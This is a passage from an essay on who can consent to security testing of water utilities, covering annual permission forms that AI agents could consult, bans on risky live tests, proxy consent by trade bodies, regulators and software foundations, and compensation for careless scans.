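Operators would answer testers' requests more often if answering were easier. A utility could fill in one form a year to permit standard scans, forbid password attempts and give an emergency number. This might take ten minutes, and the form would serve as the utility's answer to every tester. An AI agent could check the form before contacting the utility's systems. Whoever kept the forms would have to control access to them, since attackers might be interested in a list of utilities that forbid tests.

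### Customers

The last objection is that operators are the wrong people to ask, because customers suffer when the water stops. A manager may agree to a dangerous test because the tester is paying for new equipment.

Calabresi and Melamed describe a third kind of rule in property law, which forbids a transaction even when both sides want it. Suppose a landowner wants to sell to a polluter who would harm many neighbours. The neighbours would find it hard to organise and pay the landowner not to sell, and working out what the polluter owes each of them could be expensive. If the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, banning the sale is simpler. Similarly, the law could forbid live tests on the equipment that doses chlorine, even if the manager agrees to them, and require testers to use a spare controller in a workshop.

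Most tests are less dangerous than that, so consulting hospitals beforehand and publishing the results after repairs should be enough. The operator would still need to consent, because the manager knows more about the pumps than the customers do.

### Who could speak for many operators

If 1,000 operators can't all answer, a representative might answer for them. Fung argues that people can influence a decision indirectly by delegating it, so representation is compatible with the idea that everyone affected should have a say. Nozick is stricter, holding that an association has only the rights its members have transferred to it. Under that condition, a trade body can't permit an agent to enter the systems of a utility that never joined, or of a member that joined without transferring the right to give that permission.

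He also denies that a majority can create a right that no individual had. If 51% of a trade body's members vote for a test, they can permit it on their own systems but not on those of the other 49%. For most tests this isn't a problem, since the tester can leave out anyone who objects. A developer releasing a model can't leave anyone out, but in that case the trade body is giving an opinion on its members' behalf, not permission to enter their systems. A majority view with the minority's objections attached would still be useful.

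Sector information-sharing centres such as WaterISAC are well suited to passing on warnings and taking part in consultations, because their staff know the equipment and how to reach their members. They are much less suited to giving consent on operators' behalf. Most water systems don't belong to WaterISAC, so its permission couldn't cover them. Its members presumably joined to receive information, so they would have to authorise it to consent for them. It could ask for that authority when they renew their membership, with one tick box for standard scans and another for anything that involves a password.

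A regulator covers the whole sector, including utilities that belong to no industry group. Its authority comes from legislation, so it doesn't need each utility's consent, but it can't go beyond the powers the legislature gave it. It is the natural body to limit the total number of scans, because no single operator or scanner can control the total. However, it may not get frank information, because a utility that fears a fine won't want to tell its regulator which controllers are fragile. Keeping test managers separate from supervisors, as in the European bank tests, would help.

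Software foundations can speak for maintainers. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, asked its projects to describe what a scanner should look for. A foundation could also agree to a schedule for reports, or ask a finder to hold back minor ones. But it can't permit anyone to test a waterworks that runs its software, because it has no authority over the waterworks and probably doesn't know it exists. It also can't speak for the many projects, such as curl, that don't belong to a foundation.

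There is also a case for letting representatives claim compensation on operators' behalf. Nozick imagines a polluter who imposes a cost of 20 cents on every American. Nobody would sue over 20 cents, so he suggests letting a lawyer sue for everyone and share out the money. A careless scan can have the same effect. If 60,000 network administrators each spent five minutes dealing with one, they would lose 5,000 hours, worth $250,000 at $50 an hour. None of them would find it worthwhile to complain, but a trade body could make a single claim for them all.

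For proxy consent to be legitimate, operators should have chosen the representative, or a law should have authorized it. Operators should know what the representative can agree to and be able to withdraw before a test begins. The representative shouldn't gain from consenting. A trade body that gets free model access from an AI company has a reason to please that company, and should at least disclose the arrangement.

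A survey can check whether a representative reflects the people it speaks for. Before a trade body approved a test of 1,000 utilities, it could phone 100 of them at random. If 100 of the 1,000 objected, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If only ten objected, there would be about a 35% chance of missing them all. A survey can therefore show that a proposal is unpopular, but it can't replace each utility's right to withdraw, because the few that object may have the most fragile equipment.
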